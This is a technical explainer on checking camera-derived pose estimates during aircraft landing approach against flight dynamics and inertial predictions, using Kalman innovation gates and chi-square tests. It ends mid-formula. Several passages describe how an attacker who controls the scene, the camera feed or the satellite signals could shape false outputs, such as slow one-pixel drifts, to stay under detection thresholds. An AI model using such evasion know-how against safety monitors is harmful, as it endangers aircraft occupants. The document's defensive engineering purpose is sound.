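# Flight-dynamics and temporal plausibility checks on camera outputs during landing approach

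## What does a landing camera report, and what is a plausibility check?

Vision-based landing uses a camera and image-processing software to work out where an aircraft is relative to a runway as it descends. The software can be wrong because of glare, a fault, an unfamiliar airport or deliberate interference, and a wrong position close to the ground is dangerous. One defence is a plausibility check. Before the navigation system uses a camera output, the check compares it with what the aircraft could physically have done since the previous output. For example, an aircraft cannot jump twenty metres sideways in a thirtieth of a second or turn without its gyroscopes registering the turn. Most of the direct evidence on such checks comes from satellite navigation, small drones and road vehicles, so it applies only partly to runway approaches.

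### The approach

According to the textbook chapter *Landing Systems*, an aircraft on a normal flight descends until it meets the extended centre line of the runway, then flies a final approach and touches down within a few feet of the intended point. According to *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, by Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, the final segment of a precision approach begins about 7 nautical miles (13 km) from the threshold, the start of the runway's landing surface. From there the aircraft descends in a nearly straight line at an angle of about 3 degrees.

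The example used throughout is an aircraft flying at 70 m/s down a 3-degree path towards a runway 45 m wide. It sinks at about 3.7 m/s. Its camera takes 30 frames per second and has a focal length of 3,000 pixels, so an object's width in pixels is 3,000 times its real width divided by its distance.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a set of runway images for training landing software, defines the approach as the stretch from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold, with the aircraft aiming at a point 305 m beyond the threshold. The example aircraft covers that stretch in about 82 seconds, while its camera takes almost 2,500 pictures. The aircraft descends from a height of 330 m to 31 m. In the images, the near end of the runway grows from 22 pixels across to about 480, and the width of runway covered by one pixel shrinks from 2 m to 9 cm.

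### From picture to pose

The navigation system needs the aircraft's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the runway. The pose consists of six numbers, three for position and three for the angles of pitch (nose up or down), roll (wings tilted) and yaw (nose left or right).

Bougacha and colleagues describe the usual three-stage chain. First, a neural network finds the runway and draws a box around it. The software then crops the image to that box, and a second stage locates the runway keypoints, which are points with known real-world positions, such as the four corners. The last stage computes the pose from the keypoints and can use ordinary geometry instead of machine learning.

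The geometry works by trial and adjustment. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, state it as a search for the position p and rotation R that minimise

Σ ‖yᵢ − project(ξᵢ; p, R)‖²

Here ξᵢ is the known location of keypoint i in the world, yᵢ is where the network detected it in the image, and "project" computes where a camera at that pose would see it. The solver starts with a guess at the pose, computes where the corners should appear, and adjusts the guess until the computed corners are as close as possible to the detected ones. Valentin and colleagues also train the network to estimate each keypoint's uncertainty, so that the solver can give less weight to a blurred corner than to a sharp one.

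The shape of the runway in the image makes the problem solvable. If the aircraft yaws to the left, the runway slides to the right in the image and keeps roughly the same shape, but if the aircraft moves sideways, the runway also leans. For an aircraft 10 m off the centre line with its wings level, the centre line leans by about 2 degrees at a height of 330 m and by about 18 degrees at 31 m. A small error in the keypoints can therefore look like a large sideways displacement when the aircraft is far from the runway.

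The result also depends on the accuracy of the map. Bougacha and colleagues compared an open database of runway corners with their image sources and found errors of usually a few metres, and sometimes more where an airport had repainted its markings. If all four corners are wrong by the same amount, the pose is wrong by that amount too, and the error can't be detected from the image.

Some designs don't compute a complete pose from each image. Thys and colleagues pass the direction from the camera to each runway landmark directly to the navigation filter, which combines those directions with its other measurements. "Camera output" can therefore mean a pose, a set of keypoints or a set of directions, and a plausibility check can work on any of them.

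### Inertial measurements and the Kalman filter

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains gyroscopes, which measure how fast the aircraft is rotating about each of its three axes, and accelerometers, which measure acceleration along those axes. The accelerometer readings do not separate gravity from changes in speed, so an accelerometer at rest on a table registers 9.8 m/s² upwards. The navigation computer adds up the rotation rates over time to track orientation, uses the orientation to remove gravity, then adds up the remaining acceleration to get velocity and the velocity to get position.

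An IMU needs no outside signal and takes many measurements between two camera frames. Estimating position means summing those measurements, so their errors accumulate. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 m/s² too high produces a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute. Aircraft-grade units have much smaller errors, but these grow in the same way, and another sensor has to correct them. In the design of Thys and colleagues, a barometric altimeter steadies the height estimate, and satellite positions or camera measurements correct the rest.

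The usual tool for combining these sources is the Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. In the prediction step, the filter uses the IMU to move its last estimate forward in time, and it increases the estimate's uncertainty because inertial measurements are imperfect. In the correction step, the filter shifts its estimate part of the way towards a new measurement. The shift is larger when the measurement is more reliable relative to the estimate.

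Suppose the filter predicts that the aircraft is 2 m right of the centre line, give or take 1 m, and the camera measures 5 m right, give or take 2 m. The 3 m difference between measurement and prediction is called the innovation. The filter weights each value by the inverse of its squared uncertainty, so the prediction counts four times as much as the measurement, and the estimate moves one fifth of the way towards the measurement, to 2.6 m. Its uncertainty shrinks to about 0.9 m, and the cycle repeats with the next frame.

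Thys and colleagues use a common variant, the error-state Kalman filter, which estimates the errors in the inertial solution instead of estimating the position directly. They mention an earlier European-Japanese project, VISION, whose error-state filter also accounted for image-processing delay. This delay also matters to a plausibility check, because at 70 m/s an image that is a tenth of a second old shows the runway from 7 m further back. Comparing that image with the current prediction will produce a disagreement even when there is no fault or attack.

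### What a plausibility check compares

Some checks need only one image. The four corners of a runway give eight image coordinates, but a pose has only six unknowns, so two extra values are available to check consistency. Valentin and colleagues solve for the pose, project the known corners back into the image and measure their distance from the detected corners, relative to the network's reported uncertainty. A large mismatch means that the detected points do not form a possible view of that runway, and the system rejects them. The technique comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to find a faulty satellite. Valentin and colleagues added it because a network can report low uncertainty and still be badly wrong on images unlike its training data.

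If four false corners together form a perfect view of the runway from the wrong place, they produce no mismatch. To catch them, the system needs information from outside the image. A temporal plausibility check supplies this from the recent past and the physics of flight. The comparison draws on three sources.

Inertial rates provide the most direct check. The inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures how the aircraft has turned and accelerated since the last frame, so the filter can predict where the runway should now appear. The difference between the camera output and this prediction is called the innovation. If the innovation exceeds a limit called the gate, which the filter can scale to its own uncertainty, the system rejects the camera output.

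Limits based on known approach dynamics can be set without measuring the present flight, because an aircraft on final approach keeps within a narrow range of speeds, descent rates and bank angles, and close to a published path. The ranges in *LARD 2.0* show roughly how much such limits can exclude on their own. *LARD 2.0* uses them to decide which images belong in a training set, but a monitor could apply similar ones. Within 2,500 m of the threshold, they allow up to 10 degrees of roll, and they require the aircraft to stay within 3 degrees of the centre line as seen from the threshold. The permitted area extends about 15 m to each side of the centre line at a distance of 280 m, and 314 m to each side at 6,000 m. The latter is seven times the width of the runway, so a false position could drift a long way without leaving the area. Limits on how quickly the position can change are much harder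 for a false position to satisfy than limits on the position itself.

Tracking across frames links the detections of one runway corner in successive pictures into a track, then checks whether the corner moves in the image as a fixed point on the ground should. As the aircraft flies closer, the runway must grow in the image and its corners must spread apart. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple related monitor for object detectors, which flags objects of abnormal size or position and objects that vanish or change label between frames.

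Dario and colleagues sort the monitors for such software into three families: those that check whether the operating conditions are the intended ones, those that look for images unlike the training data, and those that look for anomalous behaviour in the model itself, including its outputs. Plausibility checks belong to the last family. Their advantage over other monitors of the model is that an engineer can state what they forbid in metres and degrees, whereas a rule about the activity of neurons inside a network has no such meaning. However, the scheme came from the study of faults, and an attacker, unlike a fault, can choose errors with the check in mind.

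### Three kinds of attacker

How much an attacker can achieve depends on what the attacker controls.

An attacker near the airport may control only objects or lights in the scene, such as painted markings, panels, lamps or a projector. The camera then works correctly but photographs something misleading. Because a false marking on the ground has a real location, its image must grow and drift as the aircraft approaches, just as the image of a true marking would.

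An attacker who has tampered with the camera, its data link or its software can put the runway anywhere in any frame, but controls only the image data. The gyroscopes, accelerometers and altimeters still measure the real flight, so every false frame must be consistent with their readings to pass a plausibility check.

The third attacker controls the image data and other sensors, for example by broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals (spoofing) while altering the pictures. Two sources that would otherwise have conflicted can then give the same false position. Thys and colleagues keep satellite and camera navigation in separate filters, which share the IMU and the barometric altimeter, to keep the risks of failure apart. The separation would also let a system compare the two solutions, but their design switches to the camera when the satellite service is unavailable, so there is then no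 satellite position to compare.

### Two ways to be wrong

A check against any of these attackers, or against ordinary faults, can fail in two ways. It can reject a camera output that was good enough to use, which is a nuisance rejection, or accept one that is dangerously wrong, which is a missed detection. Tightening the gate reduces missed detections but causes more nuisance rejections, especially in turbulence.

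At 30 frames per second, rejecting one good frame hardly matters, but a long run of rejections can force the crew to abandon the approach. A missed detection is more serious because it can steer the aircraft towards the ground beside the runway while the displays look normal. Thys and colleagues derive allowed rates for both kinds of error. They define an integrity failure as a navigation error that exceeds a set limit without a timely alert. Their "false alarm" differs slightly from a nuisance rejection, because a filter can drop a single frame without alerting anyone.

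### Camera-based landing in late 2026

Certified automatic landing works without a camera. Thys and colleagues explain that guidance on the final approach has traditionally come from the radio beams of the instrument landing system or from corrected satellite positions. For the last part of the descent, conventional automatic landing systems also need automatic throttle control and a radar altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, according to *Development of an Autoland System for General Aviation Aircraft*.

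Garmin Autoland, which lands a small aircraft when the pilot cannot, follows the same pattern. Garmin said at launch that Autoland considers only runways with a GPS approach that gives both lateral and vertical guidance. Twin & Turbine (2019) reported that the company's engineers first tried to fly the last stretch on GPS alone, but the results varied with that day's signal quality, so they added a radar altimeter. Garmin's Phil Straub told Avionics News (2021) that GPS altitude is not accurate enough for landing. Garmin mentions no camera in the launch announcement or in the one extending Autoland to the King Air 350 (Garmin, 2025).

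American and European regulators certified the system in 2020. Franklin (2021) states in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European regulator EASA, that it is for emergencies only. Comoglio (2026) reports in *Garmin Autoland Reaches 2,500 Aircraft Across 15 Models* that it was on more than 2,500 aircraft of 15 models by October 2026.

Many airliners carry cameras that help the crew see during approach and taxiing. Thys and colleagues write that these rarely receive "operational credit", meaning that they seldom allow the crew to fly an approach they could not otherwise fly. The system they propose would support the crew down to the decision altitude, the height at which the pilots must see the runway or go around. Even for that purpose, they assume that weather obscures the camera's view on one approach in twenty. The images in *LARD 2.0* show only good weather.

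The work closest to camera-based runway landing is in research and flight testing. Thys and colleagues count the flights of C2Land, a project led by the Technical University of Braunschweig, among the most advanced demonstrations so far. C2Land combines optical and inertial data with ordinary satellite positioning and is intended for airports without landing equipment on the ground. Airbus's A³ unit took part in the work of Valentin and colleagues, and Airbus and Thales took part in *LARD 2.0*.

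An autonomous landing shows that software can fly the aircraft, but not that a camera located the runway. This applies to Merlin's automated landing at the Oshkosh air show, which Walsh (2026) reported in July in *Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh*.

Seapower Magazine's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026) describes US Navy tests in which computer vision played a part in landing a drone on moving ships without GPS or a pilot's control. The deck's motion makes plausibility checks harder than they are for a runway, because the drone's IMU cannot measure it. A runway does not move, so any change in its appearance must come from the aircraft, the air and light in between, or an error.

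## How far can an aircraft on approach move between camera frames?

In the thirtieth of a second between two frames, the example aircraft flies 2.3 m forward and sinks 12 cm. A check can predict nearly all of this movement from the aircraft's velocity at the previous frame. The prediction is wrong only if the velocity changes, and on an approach such a change shifts the aircraft by a few millimetres per frame.

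### Speed, descent and acceleration

Airlines call an approach "stabilised" when it stays within set limits on speed, descent and alignment. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Stabilized Approach*, a briefing note for airlines and pilots, recommends an airspeed between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it, a sink rate of at most 1,000 feet per minute, and only small changes in heading and pitch. Crews should meet these limits by a height of 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. On a 3-degree path, an aircraft reaches those heights about 5.8 km and 2.9 km before the aiming point. *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft* (Campbell, Zaal and colleagues) lists typical airline versions of the limits, some of which allow 5 knots below the reference speed and up to 25 degrees of bank.

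If 70 m/s (136 knots) is the example aircraft's reference speed, the recommended band runs from 70 to 80 m/s. Large airliners fly at similar speeds. *Statistical Data for the Boeing-747-400 Aircraft in Commercial Operations* (Jones, Rustenburg and colleagues, 2005) analysed 11,066 flights and found that most touchdowns took place at 140 to 155 knots. The recommended band applies to airspeed, but a camera measures movement over the ground. A 30-knot headwind would slow an aircraft at the bottom of the band to 55 m/s over the ground, and a 10-knot tailwind would take one at the top to 85 m/s. A fixed limit on the speed measured by the camera therefore has to allow anything from 55 to 85 m/s.

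*A Study of Normal Operational Landing Performance* (Van Es, van der Geest and colleagues, 2007) used flight-recorder data from 40,764 landings by Boeing 737s and Airbus A320-family aircraft. In two landings chosen for high wind and severe turbulence, the vertical acceleration varied between 0.8 and 1.2 g (steady flight is 1 g) and the pitch angle varied by a degree either way. The study also simulated a Fokker 100 landing in moderate to severe turbulence, in which the pitch rate stayed between about −1 and 1.5 degrees per second. These figures are examples rather than maxima, so a hard limit would need a margin above them.

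*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) sets a sideways speed limit of 3 knots as one of its formal rules for a camera-guided light aircraft in a flight simulator. The table converts all these figures into movement per frame. Its acceleration rows give the displacement beyond steady motion, which is half the acceleration times the square of the time.

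| Quantity | Figure | Effect in one frame |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 70–80 m/s | 2.3–2.7 m |
| Sink rate | up to 5.1 m/s (1,000 ft/min) | up to 17 cm |
| Sideways speed | up to 1.5 m/s (3 knots) | up to 5 cm |
| Sideways acceleration in a 25-degree bank | 4.6 m/s² | 2.5 mm |
| Vertical acceleration in severe turbulence | 2 m/s² | 1 mm |
| Pitch rate in the simulated landing | up to 1.5 degrees per second | 0.05 degrees |

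Crews are supposed to stay within the speed and descent limits, but aircraft often exceed them. According to Campbell and colleagues, only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. Nearly all the others continue towards the runway outside the limits. Campbell and colleagues add that some airlines allow a speed range of only 10 knots, which is hard to keep to in gusts.

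Shoouri and colleagues compared their rules with two real flights, a regional jet landing at New York's JFK airport and a Cessna 172 landing at Ann Arbor. Both flights broke the speed rule, which allowed speeds from 5 knots below the target to 10 knots above it. They suspected noisy measurements and described their numbers as rough estimates. Whatever the cause, a camera check with the same limits could have produced nuisance rejections on two ordinary landings.

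### The approach cone as a first filter

The simplest way to use approach data is to define a region of permitted poses and reject any pose outside it. Dario and colleagues use a cone that extends from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles (5.6 km to 150 m) before the runway. Inside it, the path angle is between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and the lateral angle is within 4 degrees of the centre line. Roll and yaw stay within 10 degrees, and pitch is between −8 and 0 degrees.

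They assume that satellite-type and inertial sensors supply the aircraft's pose, and their monitor checks whether that pose is within the ranges where the neural network should work. It could not detect the fog and blur they added to test images, because these changed the picture but not the pose. A plausibility check would instead apply the ranges to the pose that the software computes from the image.

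Used this way, the cone excludes only gross errors, as the position limits in *LARD 2.0* do. At 2,000 m, the cone extends about 28 m above and below the 3-degree path and 140 m to each side of the centre line.

The ranges also differ between studies. Bougacha and colleagues accept path angles from 1.8 to 5.2 degrees and roll of up to 30 degrees beyond 4,500 m. *LARD 2.0* draws every pose independently at random, so the data set contains no information about how an aircraft moves from one pose to the next.

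Borrowing such numbers is risky, as the pitch range shows. Jones and colleagues found that the greatest pitch angle of a 747-400 during an approach was between 2 and 11 degrees nose-up, outside the range of −8 to 0 degrees. A monitor needs pitch limits that suit its aircraft and camera angle.

### From metres to pixels

A camera measures pixels, so the value of a limit in metres depends on how many pixels the movement covers. The width of the runway in the image is

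w = fW / d

where f is the focal length, W the real width and d the distance to the near end. If the aircraft moves forward by a small distance s, the image widens by about fWs/d². A one-pixel error in the measured width changes the estimated distance by about d²/(fW). The square of the distance works against the check twice when the runway is far away, since the real growth is tiny and each pixel of error is worth many metres.

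| Distance | Runway width | Growth in one frame | Distance error per pixel of width error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 22.5 pixels | 0.01 pixel | 270 m |
| 2,000 m | 67.5 pixels | 0.08 pixel | 30 m |
| 560 m | 241 pixels | 1 pixel | 2.3 m |
| 300 m | 450 pixels | 3.5 pixels | 0.7 m |

At 2,000 m, camera noise limits the accuracy of a speed estimate, and the aircraft's dynamics hardly matter. One frame of flight widens the runway in the image by less than a tenth of a pixel. If each width measurement has a random error of about one pixel, a speed computed from two successive frames would typically be wrong by more than 1,200 m/s, which is useless for an aircraft flying at 70 m/s.

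Judging the motion over a longer time reduces the speed error. Fitting a straight line to the distances from one second of frames brings it down to about 19 m/s, and using five seconds brings it below 2 m/s. These figures assume that the errors in different frames are independent. A network probably makes similar errors on similar pictures, so the real improvement would be smaller.

At 560 m from the runway, eight seconds before the aircraft reaches it, the runway's width in the image changes by one pixel per frame. At 300 m, two frames are enough to estimate the speed to within about 28 m/s, which shows that the aircraft is moving forward. Using a quarter of a second of frames reduces the error to about 3 m/s.

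Sideways movement is easier to see. At 2,000 m one pixel corresponds to 67 cm, so a false jump of 20 m moves the runway by 30 pixels, and even a crude frame-to-frame check would catch it. A gradual shift is harder to catch. If an attacker moves the runway by one pixel per frame, each step looks like ordinary noise, yet the aircraft's apparent position drifts sideways at 20 m/s and is off by 100 m after five seconds. Comparing positions one second apart would expose the shift, because a real aircraft within the 3-knot limit would move at most 1.5 m sideways in that time.

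In Shoouri and colleagues' system, if the software detected a runway landmark far from its position in the previous frame, a Kalman filter replaced the detection with its own prediction. The pixel limit for such a test has to change during the approach, because the runway in the example widens by 32 pixels in a single frame at 100 m, a change that would clearly be an error at 2,000 m.

In their simulator results, the camera-based position estimate was wrong by an average of 4.4 m along the runway and 0.28 m across it over the last 800 m. The example aircraft moves 2.3 m forward and at most a few centimetres sideways per frame. With errors like these, a single frame would provide little information about its motion, even close to the runway.

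*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) calculates the largest pose error that a consistency check on a single image could miss, and finds that this bound grows in proportion to the noise in the keypoints. Halving the noise therefore halves the bound. The method has not yet been tested on real runway images.

Comparisons over longer intervals are less certain because the aircraft has more time to manoeuvre. A 25-degree bank displaces it by only 2.5 mm in one frame, but by 2.3 m in a second and, if the pilot holds the bank, by 57 m in five seconds. A check based on approach limits alone has to allow for this displacement. Inertial measurements remove most of the uncertainty because they record whether the aircraft banked.

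### Rotation moves the image more than flight does

An aircraft pitching at 2 degrees per second turns 0.067 degrees between frames, which moves the whole image up or down by 3.5 pixels. This shift equals the runway's growth per frame at 300 m and is more than forty times its growth at 2,000 m. In the severe turbulence that van Es and colleagues describe, a one-degree swing in pitch would move the runway by 52 pixels.

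Rotation hardly affects the measured width, but it affects any check on the runway's position in the image. If the software mistook the 3.5-pixel shift at 2,000 m for a change in height, the aircraft would seem to have moved 2.3 m vertically in one frame, a vertical speed of 70 m/s. A gate wide enough to accept that speed would accept almost any false movement.

The system therefore has to remove the rotation before it tests the rest of the motion. The gyroscopes measure the turn between the two frames, and the software subtracts the image shift that turn produces. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* gives a rough indication of the benefit. The largest undetectable position error was about ten times greater when the software solved for both orientation and position from the keypoints than when it solved for position alone.

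### Crosswind, flare and go-around

Fixed limits must allow for every manoeuvre that a crew may properly make, and three of these depart from a straight, steady descent.

In a crosswind, the pilot points the nose into the wind to keep the aircraft travelling along the centre line. The Flight Safety Foundation advises pilots to keep this correction when they first see the runway, rather than line the nose up with it. In a 20-knot crosswind, the example aircraft has to yaw by 8.5 degrees, which puts the runway about 450 pixels to one side of the image centre. At 24 knots, it reaches the 10-degree yaw limit of the cone used by Dario and colleagues. *LARD 2.0* allows 18.5 degrees close to the runway, which is enough for a crosswind of about 43 knots. Many pilots straighten the nose just before touchdown. If that takes three seconds in the 20-knot case, the runway moves across the image by 5 pixels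 per frame, although the aircraft's path barely changes.

The flare is the nose-up manoeuvre that slows the descent before touchdown. Van Es and colleagues found that it began at about 30 feet in the A320 and 40 feet in the 737, with an average peak acceleration of 1.12 g. On the example path, the aircraft reaches those heights 70 to 130 m past the threshold, when the near corners of the runway are already out of view. Its sink rate then falls well below 3.7 m/s, so a rule requiring a steady 3-degree descent would reject correct outputs in the last seconds of the flight. The time from threshold to touchdown also varies, from 2.5 to about 12 seconds among the landings that van Es and colleagues show.

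A go-around turns the descent into a climb. It can begin at any point, since Airbus tells crews to go around even from just above the runway if they cannot reach a normal touchdown point. The rules of Shoouri and colleagues forbid any climb during the approach, so a monitor built on them would reject accurate camera outputs as soon as the aircraft began to climb.

A monitor can reduce the problem by changing its limits with the phase of flight, for example when the radar altimeter shows that the flare is near or the crew selects go-around. The camera's height estimate should not trigger the change, because a false output could then switch on the looser limits. Without such a change, one set of limits must cover everything from a climb to a steep descent. Campbell and colleagues had airline pilots land in simulators from descents of 1,500 feet per minute (7.6 m/s). A limit that allows this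 rate would accept a false height that fell 38 m in five seconds, 20 m more than the example aircraft descends in that time.

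## How do inertial measurements test the next camera output?

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) records the manoeuvre the aircraft actually made, so a check that uses it can be much tighter than one based on approach limits. The navigation filter first has to turn the IMU's readings into a prediction of the next picture.

### Predicting the next picture

Suppose that the IMU of the example aircraft takes 300 readings per second, or ten per camera frame. After each reading, the navigation computer updates its orientation C, velocity v and position r:

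C ← C · ΔC

v ← v + (C a + g) Δt

r ← r + v Δt

Here ΔC is the small rotation the gyroscopes measured, a is the accelerometer reading, g is the downward acceleration of gravity and Δt is 1/300 of a second. Multiplying a by C converts the reading from the aircraft's axes to axes fixed to the ground. Adding g cancels gravity's contribution. Real systems also correct for the Earth's rotation and subtract their current estimate of each sensor's bias, a constant or slowly changing offset in its readings.

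After ten updates, the filter has predicted the pose at the time of the next frame. It then projects the known runway keypoints into the image from that pose. For example, a corner 2,000 m ahead of the camera and 10 m to its right should appear 15 pixels to the right of the image centre.

Suppose the gyroscopes record the nose rising at 2 degrees per second. At 2,000 m, the filter predicts that the runway will appear 3.5 pixels lower and 0.08 pixels wider than in the previous frame. If the network finds it 3 pixels lower, the disagreement is half a pixel. If the camera has frozen and repeats the previous frame, the disagreement is 3.5 pixels and grows with each frame as the nose continues to rise.

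### Measuring the disagreement

In symbols, the innovation is

γ = z − h(x̂)

The vector z holds the measured image coordinates, eight numbers for four corners. The predicted state x̂ contains the pose and usually the velocity and sensor biases, and the function h calculates the image coordinates expected for that state.

An innovation of five pixels might be alarming or quite ordinary, depending on how accurate the prediction and the camera are. The filter calculates the expected spread as a covariance matrix, a table that gives the variance of each coordinate and how strongly the errors in different coordinates move together:

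S = H P Hᵀ + R

P is the covariance of the predicted state. H gives how many pixels each keypoint moves when the state changes by a metre or a degree, and Hᵀ is its transpose. H P Hᵀ therefore expresses the prediction's uncertainty in pixels. R is the covariance of the camera's own errors. A network that estimates each keypoint's uncertainty, such as the one Valentin and colleagues built, can supply a new R for every frame.

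For the example aircraft at 2,000 m, suppose the predicted position is uncertain by 0.5 m sideways and vertically, which corresponds to 0.75 pixels. Suppose also that the predicted orientation is uncertain by about 0.02 degrees, or 1 pixel, and that the camera's measurement of a corner is uncertain by 1 pixel. If the three errors are independent, their variances add to 0.56 + 1 + 1 = 2.56, so the expected spread is 1.6 pixels in each direction.

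### The chi-square gate

To compare the whole innovation with a single limit, the filter calculates the squared normalised innovation:

q = γᵀ S⁻¹ γ

For a single coordinate, q is the squared innovation divided by the innovation's variance, so an innovation of three standard deviations gives q = 9. For several coordinates, the inverse matrix S⁻¹ also accounts for correlated errors.

If the errors are Gaussian (they follow a bell curve) and S is correct, q has a chi-square distribution. This is the distribution of a sum of squared independent Gaussian variables, each with mean zero and variance one, and the sum has one variable for each coordinate in the test. The designer chooses an acceptable probability p of rejecting a good measurement, and the distribution gives the threshold T that q should exceed with probability p when the measurement is good. Quartararo and Langel (2022) describe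 this standard test for satellite navigation in *Detecting Slowly Accumulating Faults Using a Bank of Cumulative Innovations Monitors*.

With two coordinates, the probability that a good measurement exceeds T is e^(−T/2), so

T = −2 ln p

For other numbers of coordinates, designers use tables or software. The table below gives thresholds for one corner, for a finished pose and for four corners together.

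| Accepted false-alarm probability p | One corner (2 coordinates) | Pose (6 numbers) | Four corners (8 coordinates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 20.1 |
| 0.001 | 13.8 | 22.5 | 26.1 |
| 0.0001 | 18.4 | 27.9 | 31.8 |

At p = 0.001, the gate for one corner is √13.8 ≈ 3.7 standard deviations from the prediction. For the example aircraft at 2,000 m, this is a circle around the predicted corner with a radius of 6 pixels, or 4 m at the runway. A false sideways jump of 20 m (30 pixels) gives a q of about 350, far above the limit of 13.8, so the filter rejects it at once.

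The gate adapts to the distance without a separate rule. At 300 m, each pixel covers only 10 cm, so the same half-metre uncertainty in position covers 5 pixels. The gate therefore widens to 19 pixels but narrows to 1.9 m in physical distance.

With a p of 0.001, the filter would reject two or three good frames in an approach of almost 2,500, if the assumptions behind the threshold hold. These assumptions often fail for cameras. Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues note in *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner* that image-processing errors are often not Gaussian, change over time and can include many outliers. Such outliers make large values of q much more common than the chi-square distribution predicts. The survey *Integrity of Visual Navigation* adds that camera navigation lacks an agreed framework for monitoring such errors, whereas satellite navigation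 has well-established methods. The chosen p is therefore a design target, and engineers would have to measure the real rejection rate on recorded approaches.

### Raw keypoints or a finished pose

The test can use either the network's keypoints directly, which is called tight coupling, or the pose a solver computes from them, which is called loose coupling.

*A hybrid navigation control solution for autonomous approach and landing* (Öman Lundin, Kraïem and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that takes the pixel coordinates of the runway corners directly as input. The paper calls the filter "loose-coupled" because of how it handles satellite data, but the camera data is tightly coupled. The earlier design by Kraïem and colleagues uses the runway's centre line instead of its corners. Its filter predicts the plane through the camera and the centre line, then compares it with the plane measured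 from the image.

Kartikeyan and Steck (2026), in *Vision Based Navigation System For An Aircraft in Approach Phase*, use a loosely coupled Kalman filter, which combines poses already computed from camera images with simulated readings from an IMU and a radio altimeter. In approaches flown by hand in the X-Plane flight simulator, the filter smoothed the camera's output, rejected spurious peaks and continued through gaps in the camera data.

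Loose coupling is simpler, since it works with any vision software that outputs a pose and lets engineers express the gate in metres and degrees. Its weakness is that errors in a camera pose differ in size by direction and can be correlated. At 6,000 m, one pixel of error in the runway's width changes the estimated distance by 270 m, while one pixel of sideways error changes the estimated lateral position by only 2 m. Errors in yaw and sideways position are correlated because both move the runway across the image. A solver that passes on the full covariance of the pose preserves most of this information. If a solver reports only a fixed accuracy in metres, the gate will be too tight far from the runway and too loose close to it.

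With tight coupling, the camera's uncertainty stays in pixels, and H converts the prediction's uncertainty into pixels. For example, at 2,000 m, the horizontal positions of the two near corners might each have 1 pixel of independent camera noise and share 1.25 pixels of prediction error. If both corners appear 4 pixels too far to the right, q is 7.8 and the measurement passes at p = 0.001. A small yaw error would produce the same shift. If the left corner appears 4 pixels too far left and the right corner 4 pixels too far right, q is 32 and the measurement fails. Each corner has moved just as far, but the runway appears 8 pixels wider, which would put the aircraft more than 200 m closer than predicted.

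Tight coupling also works with an incomplete view. The filter of Öman Lundin and colleagues accepts zero to four corners, whereas a solver needs enough corners to determine a complete pose. Tight coupling also lets a designer test each corner separately and discard only the bad one. In a loose system, one bad corner corrupts the pose, which the filter must accept or reject as a whole.

However, the checks are less informative if the vision software has already used the inertial prediction to find the runway. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Robust and Real-time Visual-Inertial Pose Estimation for Fixed-wing Aircraft Landing*, project the runway into the image from the inertial pose and search only the area around it. Their software also discards lines whose angle or position doesn't fit the inertial prediction. This saves time and removes many wrong detections, but an output selected because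 it agrees with the prediction will pass a test of that agreement. The designer should count the search area as part of the gate and record how often the software finds nothing there.

Kraïem and colleagues avoid some of this circularity by tracking the search area from picture to picture, without using the filter's position estimate. But if the tracked area and the estimate differ by too many pixels, the software moves the area to match the estimate. If the filter has drifted, this correction could move the search area away from the runway.

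### One frame or many

As with fixed limits, small errors that persist can escape a single-frame test. In the example, a one-pixel shift in a corner gives a q of 0.4, far below the threshold of 13.8. The filter accepts the shift and moves its estimate part of the way towards the false position, so the next false step also produces a small innovation. A slowly growing error can therefore pull the estimate far from the true position without q reaching the threshold on any frame.

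One remedy is to sum q over many frames. In a correctly modelled filter, the innovations at different times are uncorrelated, so the sum also has a chi-square distribution, with 8k degrees of freedom for four corners over k frames.

Suppose that a persistent error raises the average q for four corners from 8 to 10. A single-frame test with a threshold of 31.8 (p = 0.0001) would almost never detect it. Over 150 frames, or five seconds, the average sum rises from 1,200 to 1,500, while the threshold is about 1,390. The test would detect the error about 96% of the time, assuming that the filter's estimate does not shift to follow the error, which would remove it from the innovations.

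A serious drawback of long sums is that a small error in the assumed variance can greatly change the false-alarm probability. Quartararo and Langel demonstrate this with a test of eight values per measurement, the same number as four runway corners supply. They set the false-alarm probability at 1 in 10,000. When the assumed variance was 4% too small, the real probability eventually rose a hundredfold. By the same formula, that rise takes about 275 frames, or nine seconds of video at 30 frames per second. When the assumed variance was 4% too large, the probability fell a thousandfold, which would make real faults harder to detect. No one is likely to know the variance of a runway detector to within 4% in all weather and light.

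Camera errors also tend to repeat from one picture to the next. This makes the innovations correlated, so a long sum can reach its threshold without any attack or dangerous fault.

Quartararo and Langel recommend running several tests in parallel. One examines only the latest measurement, and the others sum several measurements, for example the latest two, four, six and eight. Each test receives an equal share of the permitted false-alarm probability, and any test that exceeds its threshold raises an alarm. The short sums respond quickly to large errors, the longer ones detect slower errors, and no sum is long enough for a small modelling mistake to dominate. In their satellite-navigation simulations, the tests reliably detected faults once the position error reached tens of metres. An error of that size would already put the example aircraft beside its 45 m wide runway. A camera close to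 the runway measures sideways position more precisely than ordinary satellite positioning does, so it might allow earlier detection, but the simulations did not include a camera.

The number of tests per approach also affects the false-alarm rate. Thys and colleagues base their risk calculation on one fault test per second rather than one per frame.

### How drift limits the prediction

Inertial errors are negligible between consecutive frames, but they become important when the filter has accepted no camera output for several seconds, either because the runway was hidden or the outputs failed the test.

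A constant accelerometer bias b produces a velocity error of bt after t seconds and a position error of

½ b t²

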